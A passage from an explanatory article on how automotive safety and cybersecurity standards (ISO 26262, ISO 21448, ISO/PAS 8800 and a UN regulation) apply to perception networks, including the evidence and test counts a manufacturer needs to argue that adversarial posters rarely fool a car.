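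The gap is probably narrower in practice. The regulation also requires manufacturers to consider any other relevant risk, and a poster that deceives a camera would seem to qualify. A team working to ISO 21448 should also test the system on pictures of signs on buses and billboards, since these appear without any attacker. Neither safety tests nor security tests reliably catch a pattern that someone optimised against this particular network, because ordinary traffic won't contain it and conventional security tests are designed to find break-ins. A company whose safety and security teams work separately could easily miss it.

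### The evidence a manufacturer has to show

The usual form of argument is a safety case, which connects a claim such as "the car stops for pedestrians" to the tests and analyses that support it. For hardware, part of the evidence is a calculated failure rate. ISO 26262 sets a target of less than one dangerous random hardware failure in 100 million hours for the most critical functions. This target does not cover perception errors. If the neural network dangerously misses an obstacle once in 100,000 hours, making a chip that already meets the target ten times more reliable reduces the total risk by less than 0.1 percent.

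Under ISO 21448, which covers weaknesses in the design, the manufacturer identifies hazardous situations, tests them, searches for unknown ones and argues that the remaining risk is acceptable. ISO/PAS 8800 also calls for evidence about the learned component, for example that the training data represent the roads the car will drive on. For security, the UN regulation requires a certificate for the manufacturer's security management, which is valid for at most three years, and then a risk assessment and tests for each type of vehicle. The manufacturer also has to watch for new attacks after the sale and report to the authority at least once a year.

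None of these documents sets a limit on how often a poster may fool a car, so the manufacturer has to propose one and defend it. If the limit is 1 percent of passes, showing with 95 percent confidence that the car meets it for one poster takes about 300 passes without the poster fooling it, in each kind of light and weather that matters. A different poster, or a new version of the network, would need its own tests.
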